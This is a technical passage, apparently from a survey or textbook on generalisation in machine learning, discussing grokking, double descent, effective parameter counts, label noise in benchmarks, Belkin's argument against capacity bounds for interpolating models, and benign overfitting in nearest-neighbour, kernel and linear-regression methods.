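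Grokking is an extreme version of this, in which a network fits its training set early but predicts well only much later. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small transformer on half of all division problems modulo 97. Its training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps, but it improved very little on the other half in the first 100,000 steps and needed almost a million to do as well there. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced grokking on images and text, and Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression. Prieto and Barsbey (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, attribute the delay to a phase in which training mainly scales up the network's output scores. Jeffares and van der Schaar consider grokking mostly a feature of small artificial datasets. *A Pre-Training Analogue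 of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) reports a related delay in small language models. It sorted test items on five points of grammar by the models' exposure to them in training, and accuracy rose first on the exposed items. The analogy is rough because the models may have seen the same grammatical rules elsewhere.

### Counting parameters differently

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar argue in *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) that in several simpler methods the second descent comes from how researchers count parameters. One of the original examples used decision trees, which sort examples into groups called leaves. The parameter count first grows because a single tree gets more leaves, then, once the tree can't usefully get any more, because the method averages more trees. Adding leaves gives a U-shaped or L-shaped error curve, and adding trees gives a falling one. The double descent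 curve is the first followed by the second. Curth and colleagues could move or remove the peak by switching from leaves to trees earlier.

Linear regression has a similar switch. With more than n features, the minimum-norm interpolator is the same as an ordinary regression on n combinations of the features. Adding features improves these combinations, but the regression still fits only n coefficients. Curth and colleagues produced several peaks, including some away from the interpolation threshold, by controlling the two effects separately.

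They then replaced the raw parameter count with a measure of how much a model averages. In all of these methods, a prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, s₁(x)y₁ + … + sₙ(x)yₙ. The effective number of parameters on a set of inputs is

p = n · average over x of [s₁(x)² + … + sₙ(x)²]

A rule that averages the k nearest neighbours gives each a weight of 1/k, so its effective number of parameters p is n/k, where n is the number of training examples. With 50,000 training examples, the rule has 50,000 effective parameters when k is 1 and 5,000 when k is 10.

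The value of p depends on whether it is measured on the training inputs or on new ones. In linear regression beyond the threshold, the prediction on each training input equals that input's label, so p stays at n. On new inputs the model can average over many labels, and p falls as features are added. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against p measured on new inputs, the double descent curves for trees, boosting and linear regression became U-shaped.

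They deliberately left out deep networks, whose predictions aren't obviously weighted sums of the training labels. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar, 2024) partly fills this gap by approximating each training step as linear. In networks with one hidden layer trained to tell cats from dogs, p on the training images rose with width, while p on new images fell beyond the interpolation threshold. The method needs gradients for every training and test example at every step, which is probably impractical for very large networks.

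Another way to count parameters is by effective dimensionality, roughly the number of directions in weight space that the training data determine. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) reports that this number tracks test performance in linear models and deep networks with nearly zero training loss. Curth and colleagues object that effective dimensionality doesn't decrease beyond the interpolation threshold in linear regression, so it can't explain the second descent there. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) also argues that double descent isn't specific to deep learning, and that larger interpolating networks can be easier to compress.

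These results weaken the claim that double descent refutes the classical trade-off between fit and complexity, but they don't make training risk more informative. A model beyond the threshold has zero training risk regardless of its value of p on new inputs, and calculating that value requires new inputs but not their labels.

### True risk that rises while training risk falls

Interpolation can reduce test accuracy. In the ImageNet experiments of Zhang and colleagues, test accuracy without regularisation peaked at 63.2% during training but ended at 59.8%. With only weight decay, it fell from 72.6% to 67.2%. They used the test set to pick the best stopping point, which biases the peak figures upward. But with 50,000 test images, the union bound gives a margin of only about one percentage point even for 1,000 candidate stopping points, so the drops are mostly real. On CIFAR-10, they saw no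 benefit from stopping early.

In *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) show that a second descent may not reverse the harm from overfitting. Diffusion models, which generate images, are trained to predict the random noise that has been added to an image. The true risk is the expected square loss on new images with new noise. The researchers trained networks with 29,000 to 240 million parameters on 512 to 8,192 photographs of faces. They paired each photograph with m fixed noise patterns, so n photographs gave n·m training pairs.

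They also analysed a simpler model mathematically. The test loss starts to rise when the number of parameters is on the order of n, but doesn't peak until around n·m. It then falls again and levels off above its first minimum. In practice m is often about 2,000, so the peak lies at very large model sizes and ordinary diffusion models are on the rising part of the curve.

To find the cause, Urfin and colleagues also measured the loss on the training photographs with fresh noise. In large networks this loss became very small. The networks had learned to remove new noise from photographs they had trained on, but the best way to do that is to memorise the photographs. Beyond the peak, the spread of a large model's predictions shrinks in both ordinary regression and diffusion models. The systematic error also shrinks in ordinary regression, but in diffusion models it keeps growing until it levels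 off. Large networks still did best when training stopped early, and they then outperformed unregularised networks of any size.

### When loss and error disagree

So far, "risk" has meant either an error rate or an average loss, and the two can move in opposite directions on the same test set. Most classifiers are trained on the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln p when the model assigns probability p to the correct label.

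Suppose that early in training a model gets 90 of 100 test photographs right, giving the correct label a probability of 0.8 on those and 0.4 on the rest. Its average loss is 0.9 × 0.22 + 0.1 × 0.92, or about 0.29. Later it gets 93 right, giving the correct label a probability of 0.99 on those and 0.001 on the other seven. Its average loss is then 0.93 × 0.01 + 0.07 × 6.9, or about 0.49. The error rate has fallen from 10% to 7%, but the loss has risen by about two thirds.

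Training encourages this kind of overconfidence. Neyshabur and colleagues point out that cross-entropy never reaches zero, even when the model labels every training example correctly. Scaling up the weights then brings it closer to zero, so training can keep increasing them indefinitely. Multiplying all the output scores by the same factor doesn't change which label has the highest score, so the error rate stays the same. But the loss on a misclassified test photograph eventually grows in proportion to that factor.

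Power and colleagues note that practitioners often see small improvements in accuracy after the loss on held-out data has stopped falling. In their division example, the held-out loss rose between about step 100 and step 100,000 before it fell again. Someone who stopped training when the loss first rose would have missed nearly all of the later improvement in accuracy.

Anyone who claims that the generalisation gap is growing has to say which loss they are measuring. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply to it unless it is capped.

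### Training risk above true risk

People who train networks sometimes see a higher loss on the training set than on the test set. An exact risk minimiser can't show this pattern on average. As before, f̂ is the model in H with the lowest training risk, f* is the one with the lowest true risk, and H is fixed in advance. Averaging over all possible training sets gives

E[R̂(f̂)] ≤ E[R̂(f*)] = R(f*)

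R(f*) ≤ E[R(f̂)]

The first inequality holds because no model in H has a lower training risk than f̂. The equality holds because f* doesn't depend on the training set. The last line holds because no model in H has a lower true risk than f*. So the expected training risk of f̂ is at most its expected true risk.

The same argument works for weight decay with a fixed strength, if training exactly minimises the sum of the training risk and the penalty. Adding the penalty to both risks in the proof gives the same inequality for the sums, and the learned model's expected penalty then cancels.

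The training risk can exceed the true risk when these conditions fail. The inequality concerns an average, so an unusually hard training set can have a higher risk than new data. If H contains a single model, this happens in roughly half of all training sets, though the difference shrinks as n grows. A procedure that doesn't minimise the training risk has no such guarantee even on average. For example, a contrived learner could output the classifier from the discussion of one-sided bounds, which has training risk 1 and true risk 0. The inequality also doesn't cover the error rate of a network that minimises cross-entropy.

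When test loss is lower than training loss, the reason is usually that the two numbers measure different things. With dropout, for example, training loss is computed with some of the network's units missing, while test loss is computed on the complete network. Suppose either of two hidden units is enough to recognise the animal in a photograph, and dropout removes each with probability 1/2. Both are missing a quarter of the time, and the network then guesses and is wrong half the time. Its training error is therefore 12.5%, even though the complete network makes no mistakes on either the training or the test photographs.

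Data augmentation makes the training images harder to classify. A crop may cut off the part of a photograph that shows the animal, while test photographs are usually whole. In Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet runs, augmentation alone reduced training accuracy from 99.5% to 92.3% and raised test accuracy from 59.8% to 73.0%. The gap fell by about half, from 39.7 to 19.3 percentage points, but training accuracy remained well above test accuracy.

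Label smoothing, which Nakkiran and colleagues used for their transformers, changes the training loss by taking part of the target probability, often 10%, from the correct label and spreading it evenly over all the labels. With 10% smoothing and ten labels, the training loss can't fall below about 0.50. A model that reaches this minimum gives every correct label a probability of 0.91. If it does the same on test examples, its ordinary cross-entropy there is only about 0.09.

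Timing can have a similar effect, because software often averages the training loss over an epoch, while the weights are still improving, but measures the test loss at the end. If the error on training batches falls steadily from 30% to 20%, the reported average is 25%. A test error of 22% at the end then looks lower than the training error, although the model's training error by then is about 20%.

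In all these cases, the reversal occurs because training and test loss are measured differently. One can check this by switching off dropout, augmentation and smoothing, then scoring the finished model on the training set with the same loss as on the test set.

Noisy training labels need a different check, because the training and test errors can both be correct for the same finished model. If 20% of the training labels are wrong and the test labels are clean, a classifier that always predicts the true label has a training error of about 20% and a test error of zero. This difference isn't a negative generalisation gap, because the two errors are measured on different distributions.

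Most of the curves that Nakkiran and colleagues plot show test error on clean labels, which is simple to convert to error on noisy labels. If noise replaces a fraction r of the labels in a ten-class problem with random wrong ones, a classifier with clean error e has an error of r + e·(1 − 10r/9) on noisy labels. For r = 0.2 and e = 0.1, that is about 0.28. A training error of 0.25 is then well above the test error on clean labels, but slightly below the test error on labels with the same noise. If training continues until the network also fits the wrong labels, the training error drops to zero and is no longer above the test error, even on clean labels.

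## Why fitting noisy labels exactly breaks these bounds

The random-label experiments do not rule out capacity terms that depend on the labels. Belkin accepts this for data with a Bayes risk close to zero. His objection concerns data with partly random labels, which some models can fit exactly while still predicting almost as well as possible.

### The noise argument

Suppose two classes are equally common, the original labels are certain, and coin flips replace a fraction q of the labels in both the training data and new data. Belkin's argument then has five steps.

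1. Every predictor has a true risk of at least q/2, because any prediction of a coin flip is wrong half the time.
2. The model interpolates, so its training risk is 0.
3. The generalisation gap is therefore at least q/2, however large the training set is.
4. A useful bound on the true risk must be below 1/2, because guessing already achieves 1/2.
5. With a training risk of 0, the bound equals the capacity term, so the capacity term must lie between q/2 and 1/2.

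For q = 0.8, the capacity term must lie between 0.4 and 0.5. If a model reaches the Bayes risk of 0.4, a bound that overstates its gap by 25% gives 0.5, the same risk as guessing. In general, the bound must overstate the gap by less than a factor of 1/q to be better than guessing. This factor is 1.25 for q = 0.8 and 5 for q = 0.2. It is the same for k equally common classes, where the Bayes risk is q(k − 1)/k and the risk of guessing is (k − 1)/k.

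Capacity bounds are rarely that accurate. Many have the form √(c/n), where c measures capacity and n is the number of training examples. For this term to lie between 0.4 and 0.5, c must be between 0.16n and 0.25n, or between 8,000 and 12,500 for 50,000 examples. c must also double when n doubles, whereas classical theory keeps capacity fixed so that the term shrinks as n grows. Many theorems also multiply c by a constant or a logarithm. A factor of ln(50,000), about 10.8, would multiply the term by 3.3 and raise it from 0.4 to about 1.3.

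Even a bound inside the range may give little information about the model. A classifier with error e on clean labels has an error of 0.4 + 0.2e on labels with q = 0.8. A bound of 0.45 on the noisy error therefore means e is at most 0.25, while a bound of 0.49 means only that e is at most 0.45.

### Kernel machines that fit corrupted labels

If every model that interpolated such labels predicted no better than chance, a vacuous bound would be the right answer. Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, showed that some models do much better. They used kernel machines, which predict with a weighted sum over the training examples:

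f(x) = α₁K(x₁, x) + … + αₙK(xₙ, x)

The kernel K measures how similar two inputs are. The Gaussian kernel is exp(−‖x − z‖²/(2σ²)) and the Laplace kernel is exp(−‖x − z‖/σ), where σ sets how fast similarity falls with distance. The Gaussian kernel is smooth, while the Laplace kernel has a sharp peak at each training example. If the training inputs are all different, solving n linear equations gives the only coefficients that fit every label exactly.

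The first tests used six datasets without added noise: MNIST digits, house numbers, CIFAR-10 in greyscale, two speech collections and newsgroup posts. The exactly fitted machines had test errors between 1.2% on MNIST and 52% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 90%. Stopping iterative training early lowered the test error by at most 2.6 percentage points compared with the exact fit.

Belkin and colleagues then randomised some of the labels. In one artificial dataset, each example had 50 coordinates, but only the first depended on the class. The two classes overlapped, so the Bayes risk was 15.9% even without added noise. The interpolating classifiers stayed within about 5 percentage points of the Bayes risk. When they raised the noise level to 80% on this dataset and on MNIST, the test error still followed the Bayes risk closely. At that level, the Bayes risk for the artificial data is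 about 0.43, so a useful capacity term would have to lie between 0.43 and 0.5.

The table shows their MNIST test errors for different training set sizes. With 10% of the labels randomised, no classifier can have an error below about 9%.

| Training digits | Gaussian, no added noise | Gaussian, 10% noise | Laplace, no added noise | Laplace, 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 9.4% | 21.0% | 11.3% | 21.1% |
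| 3,000 | 4.1% | 14.0% | 4.9% | 13.9% |
| 15,000 | 2.1% | 12.2% | 2.4% | 11.4% |

If the Laplace machine in the last row had made the same predictions after training on noisy labels as after training on the original ones, its error on noisy test labels would have been 9% + 0.9 × 2.4%, or about 11.2%. The measured error was 11.4%, so fitting roughly 1,350 wrong labels exactly raised its error by only about 0.2 percentage points. The nearest-neighbour rule, which also interpolates, had an error of 21.2%.

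The Laplace kernel fitted noise much more easily than the Gaussian kernel. On MNIST with completely random labels, training took 7 epochs with the Laplace kernel and 873 with the Gaussian, compared with 4 and 20 for the real labels. A capacity measure based on how quickly a method can fit random labels would therefore give the two kernels very different values, even though their test errors were similar.

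### How noise inflates the norm

The usual capacity measure for a kernel machine is its norm, which is the square root of the sum of αᵢαⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs of training examples. Suppose two photographs have a similarity of 0.99. If both have the label 1, the interpolating function has a norm of about 1. If one has the label 1 and the other −1, the function must change steeply between them, and its norm is about 14. Label noise creates many pairs of similar examples with opposite labels.

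Belkin and colleagues prove that, if the Bayes risk is above zero, any function that fits the training data with a Gaussian kernel has, with high probability, a norm of at least

A·exp(B·n^(1/d))

where d is the number of input coordinates, and A and B are positive constants. The function must classify every training example correctly, and a fixed share of them by some minimum margin.

The proof applies the noise argument to a capacity bound. For all functions with a norm below R, uniform convergence bounds the difference between training loss and true loss by a term that grows with V/n, where V is a version of the VC dimension for real-valued functions. Noise keeps the true loss of every function above some positive constant, but a function that fits the data by the margin has zero training loss. The difference for that function therefore exceeds the constant, so V must grow at least in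 proportion to n. With a Gaussian kernel, V grows no faster than the d-th power of ln R, so ln R must grow at least as fast as n^(1/d).

Most bounds for kernel machines contain a power of the norm divided by a power of n. The norm eventually outgrows every power of n, so these bounds get worse without limit as data accumulate. A few bounds depend only on the logarithm of the norm. Belkin and colleagues point out that these require some error in the fit, however small, so they don't cover exact interpolation.

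The theorem is less informative about realistic sample sizes. MNIST digits have 784 pixels, and n^(1/784) rises only from 1.008 for 500 digits to 1.014 for 60,000. The norms measured in experiments are better evidence, and they were a poor guide to the true risk. On artificial data with clearly separated classes, randomising 1% of the labels increased the norm more than tenfold, while the test error stayed near the Bayes risk. The norm also rose considerably on MNIST with 1% noise. It changed little on the speech dataset TIMIT even with 10% noise, probably because TIMIT's labels were already hard to predict.

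### How noisy real labels are

The noise argument applies to ordinary benchmarks only if their labels are noisy before anyone adds noise.

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for wrong labels in ten common datasets. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and five crowd workers checked each flagged example, except in the two largest datasets, where workers checked only a sample. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. The error rates ranged from 0.15% for MNIST to 10.1% for QuickDraw, a collection of sketches. These are lower bounds, because nobody checked the labels the algorithm didn't flag.

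They found a label error rate of 5.8% for ImageNet. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) puts the rate at about 12%, after trained annotators relabelled all 50,000 validation images. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) calculates 11.1% from that relabelling and 15.7% from an earlier one. For 14% of the images, the two relabellings disagree about whether the original label is right, so the rate depends a lot on who checks.

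Some training sets are noisier. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, report that 18.4% of the labels are wrong in Food-101N, which takes its labels from the web. In CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 relabelled by crowd workers, 9% to 40% are wrong, depending on which of the workers' answers are used.

The last column below shows the factor by which a bound could overstate the gap and still guarantee lower risk than random guessing. The calculation assumes that the classes are equally common, that the model reaches the Bayes risk, and that the Bayes risk equals the share of wrong labels.

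| Labels | Wrong labels | Error from guessing | Permitted factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.15% | 90% | 600 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5–0.8% | 90% | 110–170 |
| IMDB film reviews | 2.9% | 50% | 17 |
| ImageNet | 6–16% | 99.9% | 6–17 |
| Food-101N | 18% | 99% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10N, noisiest version | 40% | 90% | 2.2 |
| Two classes, q = 0.8 | 40% | 50% | 1.25 |

The share of wrong labels can overstate the Bayes risk, because some errors are predictable. Volkov and colleagues show a photograph of a sidewinder that ImageNet labels as a Saharan horned viper. If annotators always confused these snakes in the same way, a classifier could learn to predict the wrong label perfectly. Northcutt and colleagues conclude that most of the errors they found are systematic.

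Guo's figures support this. A standard ResNet-50 network disagreed with the dataset's label on about a quarter of the ImageNet validation images, and 28% of those had wrong labels. That is about 7% of all the images, while 11.1% have wrong labels. On the other 4%, which is over a third of the wrongly labelled images, the network predicted the same wrong label as the dataset. With 1,000 classes, this would almost never happen if the errors were random.

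The share of wrong labels can also understate the Bayes risk. Volkov and colleagues found that a third of the images show objects from several classes, although each image has only one original label. That label often depends on the search query that retrieved the image. A photograph of a desk with a computer mouse may be correctly labeled "mouse", but nobody could reliably predict that label from the picture.

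There is direct evidence that the Bayes risk for CIFAR-10 is tiny. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) cites a network with a test error of 0.05% on a two-class version of the dataset, and the Bayes risk can't be higher than that network's true risk. Estimating the Bayes risk from how often people disagree about labels gives a higher figure, but those people saw shrunken images, which are harder to recognise than the originals.

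On such clean data, the noise argument rules out very little. A bound of 0.3 for a CIFAR-10 classifier would be loose but far from vacuous. Belkin and colleagues accept that classical bounds may describe learning without noise, but argue that they can't explain why the same kernel machines keep predicting well as the noise increases. Their argument is a good reason to look for one explanation that covers both cases, but it doesn't prove that the classical explanation is wrong for clean data.

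### Whether trained models really interpolate

Networks reach zero training risk only if they are trained for long enough. Li and colleagues trained an image network on the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N. In a sample of that dataset, 39.4% of the labels were wrong. The network's predictions disagreed with 39.5% of the sample's labels after two epochs, but with only 0.6% after 40.

After two epochs, the training risk was about as high as the noise level, so the gap could still be small. The noise argument doesn't apply to a network that stops there, and Belkin notes that practitioners typically stop early. Fitting the noise also harmed these networks. Across 22 settings with noisy labels, retraining without the examples that Li and colleagues' method identified as mislabelled raised test accuracy by 11.5 percentage points on average. The kernel machines on MNIST lost far less accuracy from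 fitting noise, although the data and noise levels were different.

### Whether a capacity term can reflect the noise

Belkin doubts that a useful bound can exist, because the capacity term would "magically" have to reflect the noise level. This objection is strong against terms that ignore the labels. If the model can interpolate completely random labels, such a term must be large enough to cover the gap between training risk and true risk on those labels, as in the random-label experiments. With two classes that gap is 1/2, so the term is at least 1/2 at every noise level.

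A term that depends on the labels can reflect the noise even if q does not appear in its formula, and any correct bound must reflect it. Take the perceptron bound from earlier, D²/γ² divided by n + 1. Suppose the inputs have so many coordinates that a plane can separate 50,000 examples even with q = 0.8. The true risk is at least 0.4, so D²/γ² must average at least 20,000, which corresponds to a margin γ of about 0.7% of the distance D. The margin shrinks because the plane has to separate similar photographs with opposite labels.

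Any proven bound therefore meets the lower end of Belkin's range automatically, but staying below the upper end is hard. The perceptron bound is useful here only if D²/γ² is also below 25,000, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

The training data also contain plenty of information about the noise. In the nearest-neighbour example, the labels of neighbouring photographs disagree with probability about 0.18 when q = 0.2 and 0.48 when q = 0.8, so anyone can estimate q by counting disagreements.

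Li and colleagues show that a trained network still contains information about which labels are wrong after memorising them. For each training example, they compute the gradient, which shows how each weight should change to fit the label better. Memorising a label makes the gradient small but largely preserves its pattern across the weights. They flag an example if this pattern fits the labelled class better after they switch the label to the most similar other class. The method flagged 28.9% of the examples in the CIFAR-10N sample with 39.4% wrong labels, and at most 1% in clean training sets.

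Estimating the noise still doesn't give an upper bound on the true risk. When the Bayes risk is 0.1, the lookup table in the opening section has a true risk of 0.5 and the weighted interpolating neighbours have a true risk of about 0.1, so the Bayes risk alone doesn't distinguish them. A useful capacity term must also show that the model predicts accurately away from the noisy examples. Theorists have since proved a norm-based bound that does this for some linear models.

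The concession about cross-validation in Belkin's footnote weakens his argument further. If the capacity term may be any function of the data, it can be the error on 10,000 held-out labelled examples plus a margin of 0.014. If that error is 0.42, the term is about 0.434, which is within the range for q = 0.8. His argument about constants therefore covers only the usual capacity measures, such as norms and covering numbers. He can still object that a bound based on held-out examples measures the model's success without explaining it, as Nagarajan says of test sets, but that objection does not depend on noise.

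### A gap that can't vanish and a bound that is vacuous

The noise argument rules out one classical guarantee for interpolating models, that the gap shrinks to zero with more data, because their gap stays at or above q/2 however much data they are trained on.

This doesn't make every bound on the gap vacuous. With q = 0.2, the gap is at least 0.1, but a bound of 0.15 could still be correct and would guarantee much better performance than guessing. Sterkenburg and colleagues, who use q for the Bayes risk itself, show that the gap is at least q. Since no correct bound on the gap can then be smaller than q, they conclude that "such bounds would be vacuous". That follows only if "vacuous" means "never approaching zero", which is not the usual sense. They use this conclusion to argue that interpolating algorithms don't trade fit for simplicity, although the perfect fit to the training data already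 shows this. In a footnote, they accept that some bounds based on compressing a trained network are not vacuous.

Belkin's conclusion is also too strong. He writes that good predictions from noisy interpolation are incompatible with WYSIWYG bounds "independently of the nature of the capacity term", but his footnote contradicts this. His earlier papers are more careful. In the 2018 kernel paper, he and his coauthors say only that they know of no complexity-based bound with tight enough constants. In *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, they call the existence of suitable capacity bounds "open for debate".

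On its own, the argument shows only that the constants and logarithms in known capacity bounds are too large for very noisy data. A sharper proof might still produce a capacity term between q/2 and 1/2. Ruling that out would require a proof that every bound of a given kind fails on some learning problem, and for this Belkin relies on separate theorems about particular models.

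## How a model can fit noise and still predict well

We can easily turn a good classifier into an interpolating one by storing the training photographs with their labels, returning the stored label whenever one of them comes up again, and using the original classifier for everything else. The training risk is then zero, even if some of the stored labels are wrong. The true risk stays the same, because a new photograph is almost never an exact copy of a stored one.

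Such a classifier has no practical use, but some standard learning methods behave similarly. They fit an example with a noisy label by changing their predictions in a small region around it, or by changing weights that hardly affect predictions on new examples. The excess risk then depends on how often new examples fall where fitting the noise made the predictions worse.

### Nearest neighbours

The nearest-neighbour rule divides the space of possible photographs into cells, one around each training photograph, and gives every photograph in a cell the label of that training photograph. With q = 0.2, 10% of the training labels are wrong, so about 10% of new photographs fall into cells with a wrong label. More training data makes the cells smaller, but 10% of them still have wrong labels, so the true risk stays at about 0.18.

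The calculation that gave 0.18 extends to other distributions. If η(x) is the probability that photograph x has the label "dog", the rule errs on x with probability 2η(x)(1 − η(x)) when the training set is very large. The average of this probability over all photographs is at most 2R*(1 − R*), where R* is the Bayes risk. Belkin and colleagues point out in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* that the proof depends on the rule using only nearby examples.

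The usual way to improve the rule is to average the labels of k neighbours. If k grows slowly with the training set, the true risk approaches the Bayes risk, but the rule no longer interpolates. Its training risk also approaches the Bayes risk, so the gap closes, as classical theory predicts.

### Simplicial interpolation

A method can also average over several examples and still fit each one exactly. With one input coordinate, the method draws straight lines between neighbouring data points. With two coordinates, it divides the plane into triangles with training examples at their corners and puts a flat surface over each triangle. With d coordinates, the triangles become simplices, which have d + 1 corners.

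Inside a simplex, the method predicts a weighted average of the labels at the corners. Each corner's weight rises to 1 as the new point approaches that corner. For classification, the method predicts the sign of this average.

Belkin works through a simplex with one corrupted corner. Suppose that every photograph in the simplex shows a dog (label 1), but one corner has the label −1. If that corner has weight w, the average is

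(1 − w)·1 + w·(−1) = 1 − 2w

so the prediction is wrong only where w is above 1/2. This region is a copy of the simplex with every edge half as long, so it has a fraction 2^−d of the volume. That is a quarter for a triangle and 1/1,024 for d = 10. The nearest-neighbour rule would be wrong on about 1/d of the simplex.

When 10% of all labels are wrong, a simplex with 11 corners has 1.1 wrong ones on average, and many have more. For d = 10, the wrong region takes up 1.1% of the simplex with two wrong corners and 5.5% with three. Averaging over the possible numbers of wrong corners gives the share of new photographs on which each rule disagrees with the best classifier, for a very large training set:

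| Input coordinates | Nearest neighbour | Simplicial interpolation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 8.2% |
| 10 | 10% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 10% | 0.09% |

With ten coordinates, simplicial interpolation therefore has a true risk of about 0.108, compared with 0.18 for the nearest-neighbour rule and a Bayes risk of 0.1.

Belkin and colleagues prove that, for inputs spread evenly over a convex region, the excess risk in the limit of infinite data is at most of order 1/√d. This bound is loose for ten coordinates and 10% wrong labels, where it is about 0.24 and the actual excess risk is about 0.008. They also prove that the excess risk shrinks exponentially with d if η(x) stays away from 1/2, as it does in this example.

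These results need an enormous amount of data. In d dimensions, halving the distance between neighbouring examples takes 2^d times as many examples, or about a thousand times as many for d = 10. For any fixed d, the excess risk never reaches zero.

### Weighted neighbours with a singular kernel

The weighted neighbour rule from the opening section does reach the Bayes risk. For a new point x, it takes the k nearest training examples and predicts

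f(x) = (w₁y₁ + … + w_k·y_k) / (w₁ + … + w_k), with wᵢ = 1/‖x − xᵢ‖^a

The weight is a singular kernel, meaning that it becomes infinite as x approaches xᵢ. The prediction there approaches yᵢ, so the rule interpolates.

Suppose that a new photograph has 100 neighbours, ten of them with wrong labels, all at a distance of about 1, and that a = 2. The correct labels win by 90 to 10. A single wrong neighbour can reverse the vote only if its weight exceeds 81, which requires a distance below 1/9. With ten coordinates, a ball of radius 1/9 has less than a billionth of the volume of a ball of radius 1. The wrong label therefore changes the prediction only in a tiny region around it, where new photographs almost never fall.

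Under standard smoothness assumptions, the rule's excess square loss falls as fast as any method's if a is below d/2 and k grows at the right rate. That rate of decrease is still slow in high dimensions. With ten coordinates, halving the excess loss can take 64 times as much data.

Bartlett and colleagues describe such a rule as a smooth function plus spikes at the data points. In a closely related method, the singularity alone makes the function fit the data, and a separate setting controls how widely the function averages. The training risk is zero whether the function averages too much or too little, so it can't be used to choose the setting.

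An older version uses all n examples with a = d. In the talk *Predictive models from interpolation*, Hsu (2019) notes that this version also reaches the Bayes risk, though no convergence rate is known, and suggests that using only nearby examples may be essential for getting one.

Low average risk doesn't protect against inputs chosen to cause errors. If every label has some chance of being wrong, an interpolating classifier that approaches the Bayes risk as its training set grows makes errors in regions whose total volume shrinks to zero. But Belkin and colleagues prove that these regions also come arbitrarily close to every possible input. They suggest this may be why tiny, deliberate changes to an image can cause errors in neural networks that are robust to random changes.

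### Linear regression with many small directions

Neural networks and kernel machines solve an optimisation problem rather than averaging over neighbours. The simplest such problem is linear regression. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) shows when the minimum-norm interpolator can fit noise and still predict well.

In their setting, each output y is a weighted sum of the input coordinates plus noise with variance σ². With more coordinates than examples, gradient descent started from zero finds the minimum-norm interpolator. Its excess risk depends on the covariance matrix of the inputs. Its eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … are the variances of the inputs along perpendicular directions. Bartlett and colleagues define two effective ranks for the directions after the first k:

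r_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …) / λ_{k+1}

R_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)² / (λ_{k+1}² + λ_{k+2}² + …)

Both count directions but give less weight to small ones. For p equal eigenvalues, both are p. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a constant times n. This separates a few large directions from a long tail of small ones. Unless k* is comparable to n, noise raises the expected square loss, up to constant factors, by

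σ² · (k*/n + n/R_{k*})

With the largest eigenvalue scaled to 1, they call the problem benign if r₀/n, k*/n and n/R_{k*} all approach zero as n grows. The excess risk then vanishes. They also prove that these conditions are necessary, except for a logarithmic factor in the first.

Suppose n = 200 and σ² = 1. The inputs have variance 1 in five directions and variance 0.0005 in each of 20,000 others. The output depends only on the five high-variance directions, and the squares of its weights on them sum to 1. The Bayes risk is 1, and always predicting zero has a true risk of 2.

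To fit a training example whose noise is 1, the model must raise its prediction for that example by 1. The part of the example that lies in the tail has a squared length of about 20,000 × 0.0005 = 10, so adding a tenth of this part to the weights raises the prediction by 1. The tail parts of two different examples are almost perpendicular, with an inner product of typically 0.0005 × √20,000, or about 0.07. The same change therefore moves the prediction for any other example by only about 0.007.

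The model makes 200 such changes, one for each training example. Their effects on a new prediction have random signs, so together they typically move that prediction by 0.007 × √200, or about 0.1. This adds 0.01, the value of n/R_{k*} here, to the square loss. Estimating the five large weights from 200 noisy examples adds about 5/200 = 0.025, as in ordinary regression.

In their 2021 review, Bartlett and colleagues show that the tail also acts like a ridge penalty, which is weight decay for linear regression. The penalty's strength equals the tail's total variance, here 10. The penalty shrinks the five large weights by about 10/210, or 5%, which adds about 0.002 to the loss.

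The model therefore has a training risk of 0 and a true risk of about 1.04. Someone who knew which five directions mattered and ran ordinary regression on them would get a true risk of about 1.03. Fitting all the noise exactly adds only about 0.01 to the true risk, even though the gap between training risk and true risk is larger than the Bayes risk.

Each of the three conditions can fail:

| Quantity | In the example | Changed example | New value | What goes wrong |
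|---|---|---|---|---|
| r₀/n | 0.075 | Variance 0.05 in each tail direction | 5 | The tail shrinks the large weights to a sixth |
| k*/n | 0.025 | 100 large directions | 0.5 | Too many weights to estimate from 200 examples |
| n/R_{k*} | 0.01 | 400 tail directions with the same total variance | at least 0.5 | The noise leaks into new predictions |

Benign overfitting thus needs many more unimportant directions than examples. It is rare when the inputs have infinitely many dimensions and a fixed covariance. For eigenvalues of the form 1/(k^α · ln^β(k + 1)), for example, it happens only when α is exactly 1 and β is above 1. It is much more common when the number of dimensions is finite but grows faster than the number of examples, n. The large eigenvalues can then fall quickly, as long as the inputs also vary a little in every direction.

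*Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) extends the analysis beyond the usual Euclidean norm. It finds that with some other norms, whether overfitting is benign can depend heavily on whether the inputs are Gaussian, so the eigenvalues alone don't always determine it. Other theorists have since derived bounds for such regressions from modified forms of uniform convergence.

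It is unclear how much of this carries over to neural networks. Very wide networks can behave almost like linear models with many small eigenvalues. But the theorem assumes that the inputs vary independently along the different directions, and Bartlett and colleagues point out that this isn't true of the features in such a network.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

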